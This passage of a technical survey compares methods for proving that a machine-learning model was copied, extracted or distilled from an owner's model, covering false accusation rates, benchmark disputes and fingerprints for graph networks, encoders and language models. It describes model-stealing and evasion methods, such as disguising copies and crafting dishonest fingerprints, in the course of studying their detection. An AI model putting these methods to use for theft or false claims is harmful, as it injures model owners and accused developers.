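Only 9 of about 59 flags, or 15%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false accusation rate would have to fall to 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the owner would have to test about 330 independent models without a single false accusation, and most studies have far fewer models.

A flag is much more conclusive when the owner already has good reason to suspect a particular model. A derived model is 18 times as likely to be flagged as an independent one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of derivation by 18. In the screening example, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of about 15%. If other evidence, such as a former employee's access to the file, had already made the odds even, a flag would raise the probability to about 95%.

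Some tests have false accusation rates far above 5%. In 144 comparisons with independent models, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (*FIT-Print*, 2025) found rates of 4.0% for ModelDiff, 7.6% for Zest, 30.6% for IPGuard and 39.6% for SAC. These rates aren't enough to rank the methods, because published comparisons often use thresholds that aren't equally strict. But at a rate of 30.6%, a positive result would multiply the odds that a model is a copy by only about three, even if the test detected every copy.

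### False claims by a dishonest accuser

The calculations so far assume that the owner chose the fingerprint honestly, keeping adversarial examples that independent models don't share. A dishonest accuser can instead choose inputs on which independent models are likely to match, and then claim that a rival's model is a copy. Liu and colleagues show that this is possible because adversarial examples often transfer between unrelated models.

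In tests of the attack, the accuser had to register the fingerprint with a timestamp before the rival's model existed, and so could not adapt it to that model, but did have training data similar to the rival's. On CIFAR-10, an independent model with a different architecture and separate training images matched on 94.3% of a dishonest fingerprint of the conferrable type, above even the strictest cut-off of 87%. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service matched on 68.4%, where the strictest cut-off was 36%. Under the cut-offs that average both kinds of control model, an accuser whose own model had only 75% accuracy could still make a successful false claim against a rival's model with 86.3%.

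Methods that compare reactions to altered inputs have the opposite weakness, in that they can mistake independent models for derived ones. Shao and colleagues used unusually easy images, on which any competent model gives the same confident answer. On dog breeds, this reduced the average ModelDiff distance of independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for derived models. For Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the derived average of 0.095, so a well-placed threshold might still have correctly identified some of the independent models. *SELF* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models, where specially chosen inputs made two unrelated models look related under an existing fingerprint.

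A timestamp stops an accuser from designing a fingerprint around a rival's finished model, but it doesn't stop one designed to match models in general. Liu and colleagues consider several further safeguards:

- A judge can run the fingerprint on independent models trained in private, and reject it if they match too. An accuser might learn about these models by bringing many disputes, so the judge has to limit them or charge for them.
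- The judge can generate the fingerprint from the owner's registered model, and only when a dispute arises. This doesn't protect dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.
- The accuser can supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the procedure. The proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which makes it extremely expensive.
- A developer can train adversarially to resist false claims. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

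*iSeal* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint for language models, likewise has the judge assign the queries.

Shao and colleagues restrict the accuser in another way. The owner registers a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, and adjusts the inputs until the owner's model reproduces it. A suspect model must reproduce the same pattern with at most 80 wrong bits. A model that produced random bits would get about 128 wrong, with roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 80 or fewer wrong. In their experiments, all 48 derived models met this threshold, and none of the 144 comparisons with independent models did.

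The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that an independent model's bits behave like separate coin tosses, and a dishonest accuser would try to break that assumption. Shao and colleagues simulated such an accuser by optimising the inputs on independent models too, and the error rates of other independent models hardly changed, though a more capable accuser might do better.

### What a positive result can establish in a dispute

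A positive result supports the claim that, on the tested inputs, the suspect model is closer to the owner's model than independent control models of certain stated kinds are. To conclude that the suspect model was derived from the owner's, the owner must also show that those kinds include what an honest developer would plausibly have built. The owner should therefore disclose the control models and fix the threshold before testing the suspect model. Trying several methods and reporting only the one that flags the model produces a higher false accusation rate than using any one of them alone.

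Like the lineage closeness score, the other distances don't show who copied whom. Registration dates can help, but Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp when they wrote. Shao and colleagues add that there are no mature legal provisions for a third-party verifier. A positive result also can't show that the reuse was unauthorised.

An accused developer can respond by retraining the classifier as a control, under the judge's supervision, from a new random start but with the original data and recipe. The judge then measures the retrained model's distance from the owner's model. If this distance is also below the threshold, the data and recipe are enough to explain the similarity. The judge must then check where the training labels came from, because a developer who got them by querying the owner's model would also pass this test.

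## What head-to-head comparisons found

Two papers at the same 2025 conference compared many of these methods and reached opposite results for SAC, which compares correlations among a model's answers. Godinot and colleagues found that SAC detected more extracted models than any other method they tested. Tang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 65 of 72 independent models. The results differ mainly because the two teams set thresholds differently, and partly because they tested different models.

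### Six methods at the same false accusation rate

Godinot and colleagues reimplemented IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and Zest, and added two simple tests. One compares models' answers on randomly chosen images. The other, the Anna Karenina Heuristic, compares their labels on images that the owner's model gets wrong. They allowed each method 100 queries and averaged each detection rate at 5% over five runs.

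The models came from two existing collections. ModelReuse, which Li and colleagues built for ModelDiff, supplied flower and dog classifiers. SACBench, which Guan and colleagues built for SAC, supplied CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives the source collection and the detection rate at 5% for each kind of theft.

| Derived model | Collection | Random images | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Zest | SAC | Anna Karenina Heuristic |
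|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantized | ModelReuse | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | SACBench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transferred to a new task | SACBench | 48% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | Both | 71% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 91% |
| Extracted through probabilities | Both | 46% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 81% | 78% |
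| Extracted through labels | Both | 7% | 12% | 14% | 38% | 59% | 46% |
| Extracted through labels with adversarial training | SACBench | 6% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 100% | 92% |

When the copier starts from the owner's weights, the elaborate methods and the Heuristic perform almost equally well. Averaged over the first five rows, IPGuard detects 98.8% of derived models and the Heuristic 98.2%. Averaged over the three kinds of extraction, IPGuard detects 26%, the Heuristic 72% and SAC 80%. IPGuard and the Heuristic both need only labels from the suspect model, so better access doesn't explain the Heuristic's advantage over IPGuard.

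In the last row, IPGuard flagged 2% of the extracted models, which is below the 5% of independent models that the threshold allows it to flag. On IPGuard's boundary points, these extracted models resembled the owner's model less than some independent models did.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also describes correlation methods such as SAC as reliable in cases where adversarial examples work less well. This assessment is based on published results rather than a new experiment, but it agrees with the last two rows.

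The budget of 100 queries puts Zest at a disadvantage, since its default is 128,000. It seems fair to the other methods, most of which stopped improving much after about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench. Results also varied less between runs for methods that used inputs the owner's model misclassifies than for those that used adversarial examples, especially on SACBench.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

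Godinot and colleagues consider exact copying, quantization, fine-tuning and transfer learning solved on these benchmarks. Comparing models' answers on random images caught every fine-tuned copy, so testing on those copies can't show whether a more complicated method is worth using. Nearly every method will get a high overall score on a benchmark made up mostly of such cases.

They also object to combining results for light modification and extraction in one score. A thief with the model file can prune it with little computation, while extraction requires many queries and a new training run. A method can be excellent at detecting one and nearly useless for the other, so an owner needs the result for the kind of theft they suspect.

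SACBench is also easier than ModelReuse, because shared mistakes separate derived models from independent ones more cleanly. Godinot and colleagues conclude that SACBench is especially well suited to SAC, the method it was built to test. They also suspect that its models are too similar, which could make a method look more reliable than it is.

In the table, the Heuristic detected 92% of the extracted models that had adversarial training but only 46% of those without it. The first group came entirely from SACBench, while the second also included models from the harder collection, so adversarial training probably doesn't make theft that much easier to detect.

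Both collections omit some disguises that Godinot and colleagues describe. A copier could compress each incoming image before classifying it, or average the model's outputs over several slightly altered versions of the image. Either could change the label of a point just past the boundary, but would probably affect an unaltered photograph less. The table might therefore overstate how well boundary tests detect even direct copies.

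### Starting the adversarial search from a mistake

A detection method can use both boundary points and shared mistakes. Godinot and colleagues split the existing methods into parts and recombined these into about 100 new methods. In one of them, IPGuard starts its search from images that the owner's model misclassifies. On ModelReuse, this raised IPGuard's detection rate by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of 14%, which implies a rise from about 71% to about 81%.

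A likely reason is that where the owner's model misclassifies an image, it may also differ from other models, so its boundary there may be more distinctive than near an easy image. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, though, because when 100 variants are tested on a benchmark, the best one's lead is usually partly due to chance. Many of the other combinations did worse than the original methods.

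### The 198-pair comparison

Tang and colleagues extended ModelReuse to 136 models and formed 198 pairs, 126 of them related. They compared their lineage closeness score, which measures boundary distances, with six other methods. One of these, MetaFinger, trains noise images to serve as a fingerprint. Every method was right on all 28 fine-tuned and all 28 quantized models. The table shows how many of the other pairs each method got right. For an independent model, the right answer is "unrelated".

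| Method | Pruned (28) | Adversarially trained (14) | Transferred (14) | Distilled (14) | Independent (72) | All pairs (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 18 | 11 | – | 0 | 72 | 157 |
| Conferrable examples | 21 | 12 | – | 9 | 72 | 170 |
| MetaFinger | 23 | 13 | – | 10 | 72 | 174 |
| DeepJudge | 21 | 12 | – | 4 | 72 | 165 |
| ModelDiff | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 21 | 147 |
| SAC | 28 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 132 |
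| Lineage closeness | 28 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 72 | 193 |

The published total for SAC is 125, but its results add up to 132 because the total omits the seven models that SAC correctly identified as independent.

The lineage closeness score was right on 97% of pairs, and all five of its errors were on distilled models. Part of its lead comes from the 14 transferred models, which have different classes from the original. Four of the rival methods can't handle such models, and Tang and colleagues counted each transferred model as an error for those four. Without the transferred models, the lineage closeness score was right on 179 of 184 pairs (97%) and MetaFinger on 174 (95%).

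### How the cut-offs produced the disagreement

Tang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for every competing method but a tuned cut-off of 0.35 for their own. The methods measure different things, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in each.

A cut-off of 0.5 is far too low for ModelDiff, because even unrelated random vectors score about 0.75. At that cut-off, ModelDiff wrongly flagged 51 of 72 independent models (71%). Shao and colleagues used a different threshold and found a false accusation rate of 4.0%.

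SAC has a similar problem when there are many classes. With 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog, two randomly chosen images nearly always show different classes, and an accurate model gives them very different outputs. Most entries in both models' correlation tables are therefore close to zero, so the average difference between the tables is small even for unrelated models. If Tang and colleagues subtracted this difference from one to get a similarity, nearly every model would score above 0.5.

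The same scores can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the threshold. Suppose a method gives 20 independent models scores between 0.60 and 0.80, and 20 derived models scores between 0.85 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.82, it makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 40 as derived and appears unable to recognise an independent model.

The low cut-off also makes SAC and ModelDiff look better at detecting distilled models than they may be. SAC flagged 13 of 14 distilled models (93%), but it also flagged 90% of the independent models, so its detections are almost no evidence that it can tell distilled models from independent ones.

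The 0.5 cut-off may have been too high for IPGuard. It cleared all 72 independent models but missed all 14 distilled ones, so a lower cut-off might have caught some distilled models without flagging any independent ones. The version of IPGuard tested here also generated its points with projected gradient descent, a standard attack, instead of the search that Cao and colleagues designed.

### What each design can show

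Godinot and colleagues fix the rate of false accusations at 5%, which lets them rank methods whose scores have different scales. But they set each threshold using the scores of the same independent models on which they measured false accusations, so their detection rates assume a well-placed threshold. An owner has to set the threshold using other control models and may set it too high or too low.

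Tang and colleagues tested their own score under more realistic conditions by choosing its cut-off, 0.35, on 24 models that they left out of the evaluation. That cut-off also worked on new models of similar kinds. For ModelDiff and SAC, the result shows only that 0.5 is a bad cut-off. A fairer comparison would have used the same 24 models to choose a cut-off for every method.

The 72 correct clearances are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if all 72 trials were independent, the actual rate of false accusations could be about 4%. The benchmark contained only 26 retrained models, so the pairs probably reused many of them. The researchers trained all 26 from scratch, so their benchmark, like NFARD's, included no honest rival who had fine-tuned the same public network as the owner.

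The two papers don't contradict each other on whether boundary tests beat tests on ordinary inputs. Godinot and colleagues show that comparing labels at boundary points is much worse at detecting extraction than counting shared mistakes, but they did not test the lineage closeness score, which measures boundary distances. Tang and colleagues did not test the Anna Karenina Heuristic, which counts shared mistakes, or include any extracted models. Neither paper shows whether measuring boundary distances works better than counting shared mistakes.

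### Why extraction and distillation are hard to detect

Fine-tuning moves the decision boundary that a copy inherits from the owner's model. Extraction instead trains a model with its own starting boundary to fit the answers the copier collected from the owner's model, and those answers constrain the new boundary only near the images the copier submitted.

If a copier submits 10,000 ordinary images to an owner's model that is 95% accurate and receives only labels, 9,500 of those labels are correct. An honest developer with the same images and correct labels would also train on those 9,500 examples. The two training sets differ only in the 500 labels the owner's model got wrong, so any influence of that model on the copy has to come from them.

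This probably explains much of the gap between IPGuard's 12% and the Heuristic's 46%. The Heuristic tests for the kind of evidence that the 500 wrong labels leave. It still misses many copies because the owner tests images that the copier may never have submitted. The copy repeats a mistake on such an image only if it has learned a general pattern from the wrong labels.

Probabilities reveal more about the boundary than labels do. In a one-dimensional example, a cat is at −2, a dog is at 2 and the owner's boundary is at 0.4. The logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by $x - 0.4$. From labels alone, the copier learns only that the boundary lies between −2 and 2, which an honest developer would know too.

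If the service returns probabilities, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.083 at −2 and 0.832 at 2. The copier can convert these into logit differences of −2.4 and 1.6. A straight line through those two values crosses zero at 0.4, where the owner's boundary is. Real networks are not linear, so the copied boundary is much less exact. Still, every method in the comparison detected more of the models extracted from probabilities than of those extracted from labels alone.

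Adversarial training during extraction makes boundary tests even less reliable. It trains the copy to keep the same label when an image changes slightly. IPGuard uses slightly altered images that the owner's model labels differently from the originals, so the copy is trained to disagree with the owner's model on those images. The mistakes that SAC and the Heuristic test for can occur on unaltered images, which this training affects less directly.

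Tang and colleagues' distilled models had the same structure as the originals and were trained to match their internal features as well as their outputs. The researchers argue that matching these features makes a distilled model likely to reach a similar solution, and so to have a weakly similar decision boundary. Even under these favourable conditions, the lineage closeness score missed five of the 14 distilled models. A network that has a different architecture and learns only from outputs should be less likely to reproduce the boundary.

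### Comparisons in the newest papers

Three 2026 papers by the same four researchers compare new fingerprints with older ones, and each reports that its own method did best overall. None includes SAC or the lineage closeness score, which were the strongest methods in the 2025 comparisons.

In Yang and colleagues' AnaFP experiments, the Heuristic had a higher AUC than IPGuard on CIFAR-100 (0.802 against 0.725) and on protein graphs (0.854 against 0.636). The two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, and IPGuard was slightly ahead on handwritten digits. ADV-TRA, whose paths cross several boundaries, had a higher AUC than the Heuristic on all three image datasets (0.878 against 0.723 on CIFAR-10), and AnaFP's was higher still.

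These results suggest that the Heuristic succeeded in 2025 partly because the benchmarks were easy. It had detected every fine-tuned copy in SACBench, but its AUC for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models was only 0.848. Some of the 120 independent models that Yang and colleagues used probably made many of the same mistakes as the owner's model.

The Heuristic is by far the fastest of these methods at preparing a fingerprint. For a ResNet-18, it took 20 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for IPGuard and 33 minutes for AnaFP. AnaFP's time doesn't include training the control models.

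Geng and colleagues found that the Heuristic had a higher AUC than IPGuard in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture they tried, and a higher AUC than ADV-TRA in six. Their own method, IrisFP, beat all three every time. However, they describe the Heuristic as using adversarial examples that start from misclassified images, which is the combined method rather than the plain one. Their preparation time for it, 11 seconds against 59 for IPGuard, would fit the plain version better, so it is unclear which version these results apply to.

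Every method in the AnaFP comparison is weak at detecting distilled models. The table gives each method's AUC on these models; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.559 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.635 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.660 | 0.561 | 0.596 |
| Anna Karenina Heuristic | 0.616 | 0.592 | 0.765 |
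| AnaFP | 0.756 | 0.596 | 0.792 |

In this comparison, checking for shared mistakes works no better than checking boundary points, except on handwritten digits, where the Heuristic comes close to AnaFP. On CIFAR-100, none of the methods would help a model's owner much.

Yang and colleagues also report that, at one threshold on CIFAR-10, AnaFP flagged 80% of distilled models and 22% of independent ones. A flag from AnaFP therefore multiplies the odds that a model was derived from the owner's by about 3.6. The Heuristic flagged 63% of distilled models and 40% of independent ones, a factor of about 1.6, and IPGuard flagged 58% and 46%, a factor of about 1.3. An owner who began with even odds would be about 78% sure after a flag from AnaFP and 56% sure after one from IPGuard.

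The third paper, *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), reports quite different figures for the same kind of theft. Its method trains each fingerprint input together with its own small classifier, which predicts from a suspect model's output whether that model was derived from the protected one. On distilled CIFAR-100 models, the AUC was 0.816 for ADV-TRA, 0.786 for LiteGuard and 0.581 for IPGuard. In the AnaFP experiments on the same dataset, ADV-TRA's AUC was 0.561. On fine-tuned models, ADV-TRA and LiteGuard both scored above 0.99.

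A change from 0.561 to 0.816 for one method on one dataset is larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper. The two experiments used different test models, and distilled networks can differ in architecture and in how closely their outputs match the original's. A single AUC for "distillation" is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would detect a particular thief's model.

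## Suspect models with different classes or no classes

A copier can take a classifier that recognises 102 kinds of flower, replace its last layer and train it to recognise 120 breeds of dog. The copy keeps most of what the original model learned, but it never outputs the name of a flower, so its agreement rate with the original is zero, the same as for an independent dog classifier. Other suspect models output a measurement or a list of features instead of a class.

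### Bringing both models to the same task

Tang and colleagues handle transfer learning by having the owner give their own model a new last layer and train it on the suspect model's training data. Both models then have the same classes, so the owner can compute the lineage closeness score between them. The method works if transfer learning mostly changes how a model assigns classes and leaves its feature extraction largely intact. In that case, two models that shared features before the transfer should still resemble each other after it.

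Indirect measurement recognised all 14 transferred models in the 198-pair comparison. All 72 independent pairs were correctly cleared, but Tang and colleagues do not report how many of them had different classes, so this result is weak evidence that indirect measurement rarely gives false positives.

The suspect model's training data may be hard to get, since a rival has little reason to share it. The owner could collect other photographs of dogs, but should not label them with the suspect model's predictions. Training on those labels would amount to extracting the suspect model, and the owner's model would learn the suspect's decision boundary whether or not the two were related.

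Correct labels can also make independent models look alike, because both models have trained on the same images for the same task. The risk is greatest when both started from the same public network. Suppose the owner fine-tuned a public ImageNet network on flowers and an honest rival fine-tuned the same network on dogs. After the owner transfers their model to the rival's photographs, both models come from the same public network and have trained on the same dog photographs. To measure this effect, the owner can transfer several independent control models to those photographs, including one that started from the public network.

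ModelDiff and SAC need neither a transfer step nor the suspect's training data, because they compare each model's outputs only with other outputs of the same model.

### Boundary fingerprints for graph networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, called nodes. For example, it can predict the subject of each paper in a citation network. Its prediction for a node depends on the features of that node and its neighbours, so a fingerprint input is a piece of a graph instead of an image.

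*Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Canary, a method that needs only the suspect model's probabilities. Canary uses two shadow models, a surrogate that imitates a stolen copy and an independent model, and searches for small graphs on which their logits differ as much as possible. Real copies and independent models should also differ on those graphs if the shadow models resemble them.

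In experiments on six datasets, Canary detected ten types of model stealing and withstood seven types of evasion. Its F1 score for independent models (the negative class) was 35.68% higher than that of Grove, an earlier method that needs more access. This score falls when a test labels independent models as stolen or copies as independent. The percentage alone doesn't show how reliable Canary is, since rises from 0.40 to 0.54 and from 0.70 to 0.95 are both about 36%.

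In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) pick existing nodes instead of generating new graphs. They start with the nodes whose class probabilities are closest to even. (Their formula also contains the gap between the top two classes, but as printed that term is always zero.) They then add similar nodes that have many neighbours with other predicted labels.

If the suspect model returns labels, CITED computes the agreement rate on the chosen nodes. If it returns embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing each node, CITED measures how far one model's set of embeddings would have to move to match the other's. The researchers scored both versions from 0 to 100 with the measure that Cao and colleagues used to choose IPGuard's margin. On the CiteSeer citation network, CITED scored 66.5 with embeddings, compared with 63.1 for Grove. With labels, it scored 59.3, while three watermarking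 methods scored between 15 and 21.

The label result mainly shows that watermarks survive extraction poorly. It doesn't show that nodes near the boundary work better than ordinary nodes or shared mistakes, because the comparison included neither. CITED defines an independent model as one trained on unrelated data, which excludes a rival's model trained on the same public graph.

### Learning the comparison from control models

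A model that predicts a protein's properties or generates weather readings has no class boundary to search for. LiteGuard, the method of Yang and colleagues, still works on such models, because the small classifier, or verifier, paired with each fingerprint input $x$ needs only the model's output $y$. It turns $y$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$v(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot y}}$$

The list $w$ has one weight for each number in the output. Training adjusts $x$ and $w$ together until derived control models score close to 1 and independent ones close to 0. The owner then sends 100 such inputs to the suspect model and averages the scores.

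An earlier method, MetaV, trains all the inputs together with a single large verifier, and it can overfit when there are only a few control models. For CIFAR-100 images, each LiteGuard pair has 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights to adjust, while MetaV adjusts 307,200 pixel values at once, plus its verifier. LiteGuard also uses checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training, as extra control models that require almost no extra computation. Snapshots from the middle of training helped most. Very early ones give almost random outputs, and very late ones add little beyond what the finished model provides.

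Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 91 derived and 100 independent models. The owner had trained only two models, their own and one independent control, although LiteGuard could add checkpoints from both models.

| Task | MetaV, AUC | LiteGuard, AUC | LiteGuard, distilled models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 0.676 | 0.936 | 0.786 |
| Predicting a protein property | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.534 |
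| Generating housing data | 0.783 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.598 | 0.803 | 0.645 |
| Generating weather sequences | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.991 |

MetaV is at a disadvantage in this setting because it needs many control models. With 30 trained models of each kind, it performed about as well as LiteGuard did with five of each on the two tasks where Yang and colleagues compared them. LiteGuard's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer trained models.

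Distilled copies of the two generators were easy to detect, perhaps because each output contains many numbers that the copy learns to reproduce. The protein model returns only one number, and LiteGuard did little better than guessing on distilled copies of it.

Yang and colleagues call LiteGuard task-agnostic because it works with many kinds of output, but it can't compare a flower classifier with a dog classifier. Each weight in $w$ belongs to a particular output of the owner's model, and a copy with a new last layer has different outputs.

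### Encoders trained without labels

An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 or 2,048 of them, that customers use as input for their own models. Developers can train an encoder without labels by rewarding similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same photograph and different embeddings for different photographs. Changing an image slightly shifts its embedding, but the encoder outputs no labels, so it has no class boundary to measure. A customer can add a classifier to the encoder, but the classifier's boundary will depend on the customer's classes and data.

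The simplest comparison is between the embeddings that two encoders give the same image. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) stole a CIFAR-10 encoder by querying it with pictures of house numbers. The average cosine similarity between the stolen encoder's embeddings and the original's was 0.504, compared with less than 0.001 for independent encoders. Shuffling the order of the values in the stolen encoder's embeddings reduced the similarity to 0.002. This shuffling hardly affects customers, because they train their own models on the embeddings.

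Their main test adapts dataset inference to encoders. The tester divides the owner's private training images into two groups, sends the first to the suspect encoder, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings. The mixture is a probability density made of several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $h$ is an embedding, and cloud $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the total. Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 clouds for the smaller datasets and 50 for ImageNet.

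The tester then computes the average of $\log p(h)$ for the second private group and for test images from the same source. An encoder represents its training images slightly differently from new ones, and a stolen copy retains some of this difference. The second private group should therefore fit the mixture better than the test images do. If a t-test gives a p-value below 0.05, the tester concludes that the encoder is stolen. Shuffling the embeddings does not prevent detection, because the tester fits the mixture to the shuffled embeddings.

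For the CIFAR-10 encoder, four stolen copies had p-values between 0.04 and about $10^{-6}$, and two independent encoders had 0.30 and 0.37. The test also gave the right result for every stolen and independent encoder in the main experiments on house numbers and ImageNet, although one independent encoder's p-value, 0.075, was close to the threshold. Copies made with few queries were harder to detect. When the thief queried the ImageNet encoder with 50,000 images from another dataset, STL-10, the p-value was 0.063, but with 100,000 images it fell to $10^{-4}$.

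Dziedzic and colleagues assume that an arbitrator has full access to the encoders and to the owner's private data. The calculation uses only embeddings, but for ImageNet the arbitrator needs embeddings of 200,000 private images as well as those of the test images.

All the independent encoders were trained on datasets different from the owner's. The experiments therefore didn't test an independently trained encoder whose training images resembled the owner's, the case in which dataset inference wrongly flagged classifiers as stolen. Dziedzic and colleagues did guard against mismatched comparison images by merging the official training and test sets of house numbers, which follow different distributions, and splitting them again at random.

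### Places where an encoder does not respond

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, compare graph encoders without using the owner's training data as evidence. They look for stationary points, where a tiny change to a node's features in some direction $w$ leaves its embedding unchanged to first order. Suppose the owner's encoder outputs $h(x)$ and the copier disguises it as $\phi(h(x))$, where $\phi$ might rotate the embedding or add dimensions. By the chain rule,

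$$\nabla_w\, \phi(h(x)) = J_\phi\, \nabla_w h(x)$$

where $J_\phi$ holds the derivatives of $\phi$. If $\nabla_w h(x)$ is zero, the left side is zero too, so the stationary point survives any smooth disguise.

A real copy is only approximate, so the tester makes a small change to the features at the owner's stationary points, measures how much the suspect's embedding changes, and divides this by the change at random points. If the embedding changes by 0.5% at the stationary points and 10% at random ones, the ratio is 0.05, which suggests a copy. If it instead changes by 8% at the stationary points, the ratio is 0.8, which suggests an independent encoder. The tester sets the threshold using independent encoders trained on the same data. In experiments on 14 datasets and five architectures, the method recognised copies with different architectures and transformed embeddings.

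The proof assumes that independent encoders have different stationary points, much as boundary tests assume that independent classifiers have different boundaries. This assumption can fail for some features. If no competent encoder responds to a feature, changing it won't affect any encoder's output, so a match on that feature is not evidence of copying.

### Agreement on the next word

Nikolić and colleagues test language models with the agreement rate, which works poorly for image classifiers. It works better for language models because most prompts, unlike most images, have no single correct answer. The prompt "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" could continue with "manuscript", "document" or "bones", and two good models may prefer different words. The researchers also avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would complete the same way.

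On 1,000 prompts, pairs of separately pre-trained language models agreed on the next token 33% of the time on average. One of the closest pairs, two sizes of GPT-2, agreed 64% of the time. Agreement can therefore separate a fine-tuned copy from independent models much more clearly than it can for image classifiers with 99% accuracy, which agree on nearly every image even when trained independently.

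The tester uses a z-test to compare the owner's model with each control model. Suppose the owner's model matches the suspect on 50% of prompts and the closest control model on 45%. With 500 prompts,

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.45}{\sqrt{(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.55)/500}} \approx 1.6$$

which gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the 5% limit. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.013. Because the tester repeats this for every control model, a correction for multiple tests sets stricter limits for the controls that are further behind.

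The researchers built two benchmarks from public models. The first has 100 models fine-tuned from ten originals with one to four billion parameters. The second has 57 smaller originals, 383 derived models and 148 models with no known relative in the collection. The test's task was to match each suspect to its original, or to none if it had no original in the collection. Precision is the share of matches that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that were matched to the right original.

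| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts raised recall but slightly lowered precision, because the test also picked up weaker similarities between models not derived from one another.

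The test needed fewer prompts when they were chosen to make the known models disagree. For each prompt they used, Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates and kept the one that best separated the known models. This cut average agreement between the original models from 33% to 6%, and 500 such prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

The control models mattered more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. A coding model agrees more with another coding model than with general-purpose controls, so the test wrongly treats their shared speciality as evidence that one was derived from the other.

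An owner usually wants to know only whether a suspect came from their own model. Precision on that question was close to 100%, but the wrong originals in this experiment were picked at random and would seldom have been close relatives of the right one. The test would be harder if the suspect came from one size of GPT-2, the owner's model was another size, and the controls all came from other families. The owner's model would probably agree with the suspect more often than the controls would, and the test would wrongly flag the suspect as derived from it.

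A language model can also have more than one ancestor in the list, such as a public model and a fine-tuned version of it. Nikolić and colleagues' test identifies at most one model, and two close ancestors can keep each other from having a significant lead. Qiu and colleagues' procedure instead returns a set of probable ancestors.

Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for fine-tuning and other low-compute ways of adapting a model, and for copiers who are not trying to evade the test. Their results therefore don't show how well next-word agreement would detect a new language model trained on another model's answers. Such a model is the counterpart of an extracted classifier, which boundary tests often miss.
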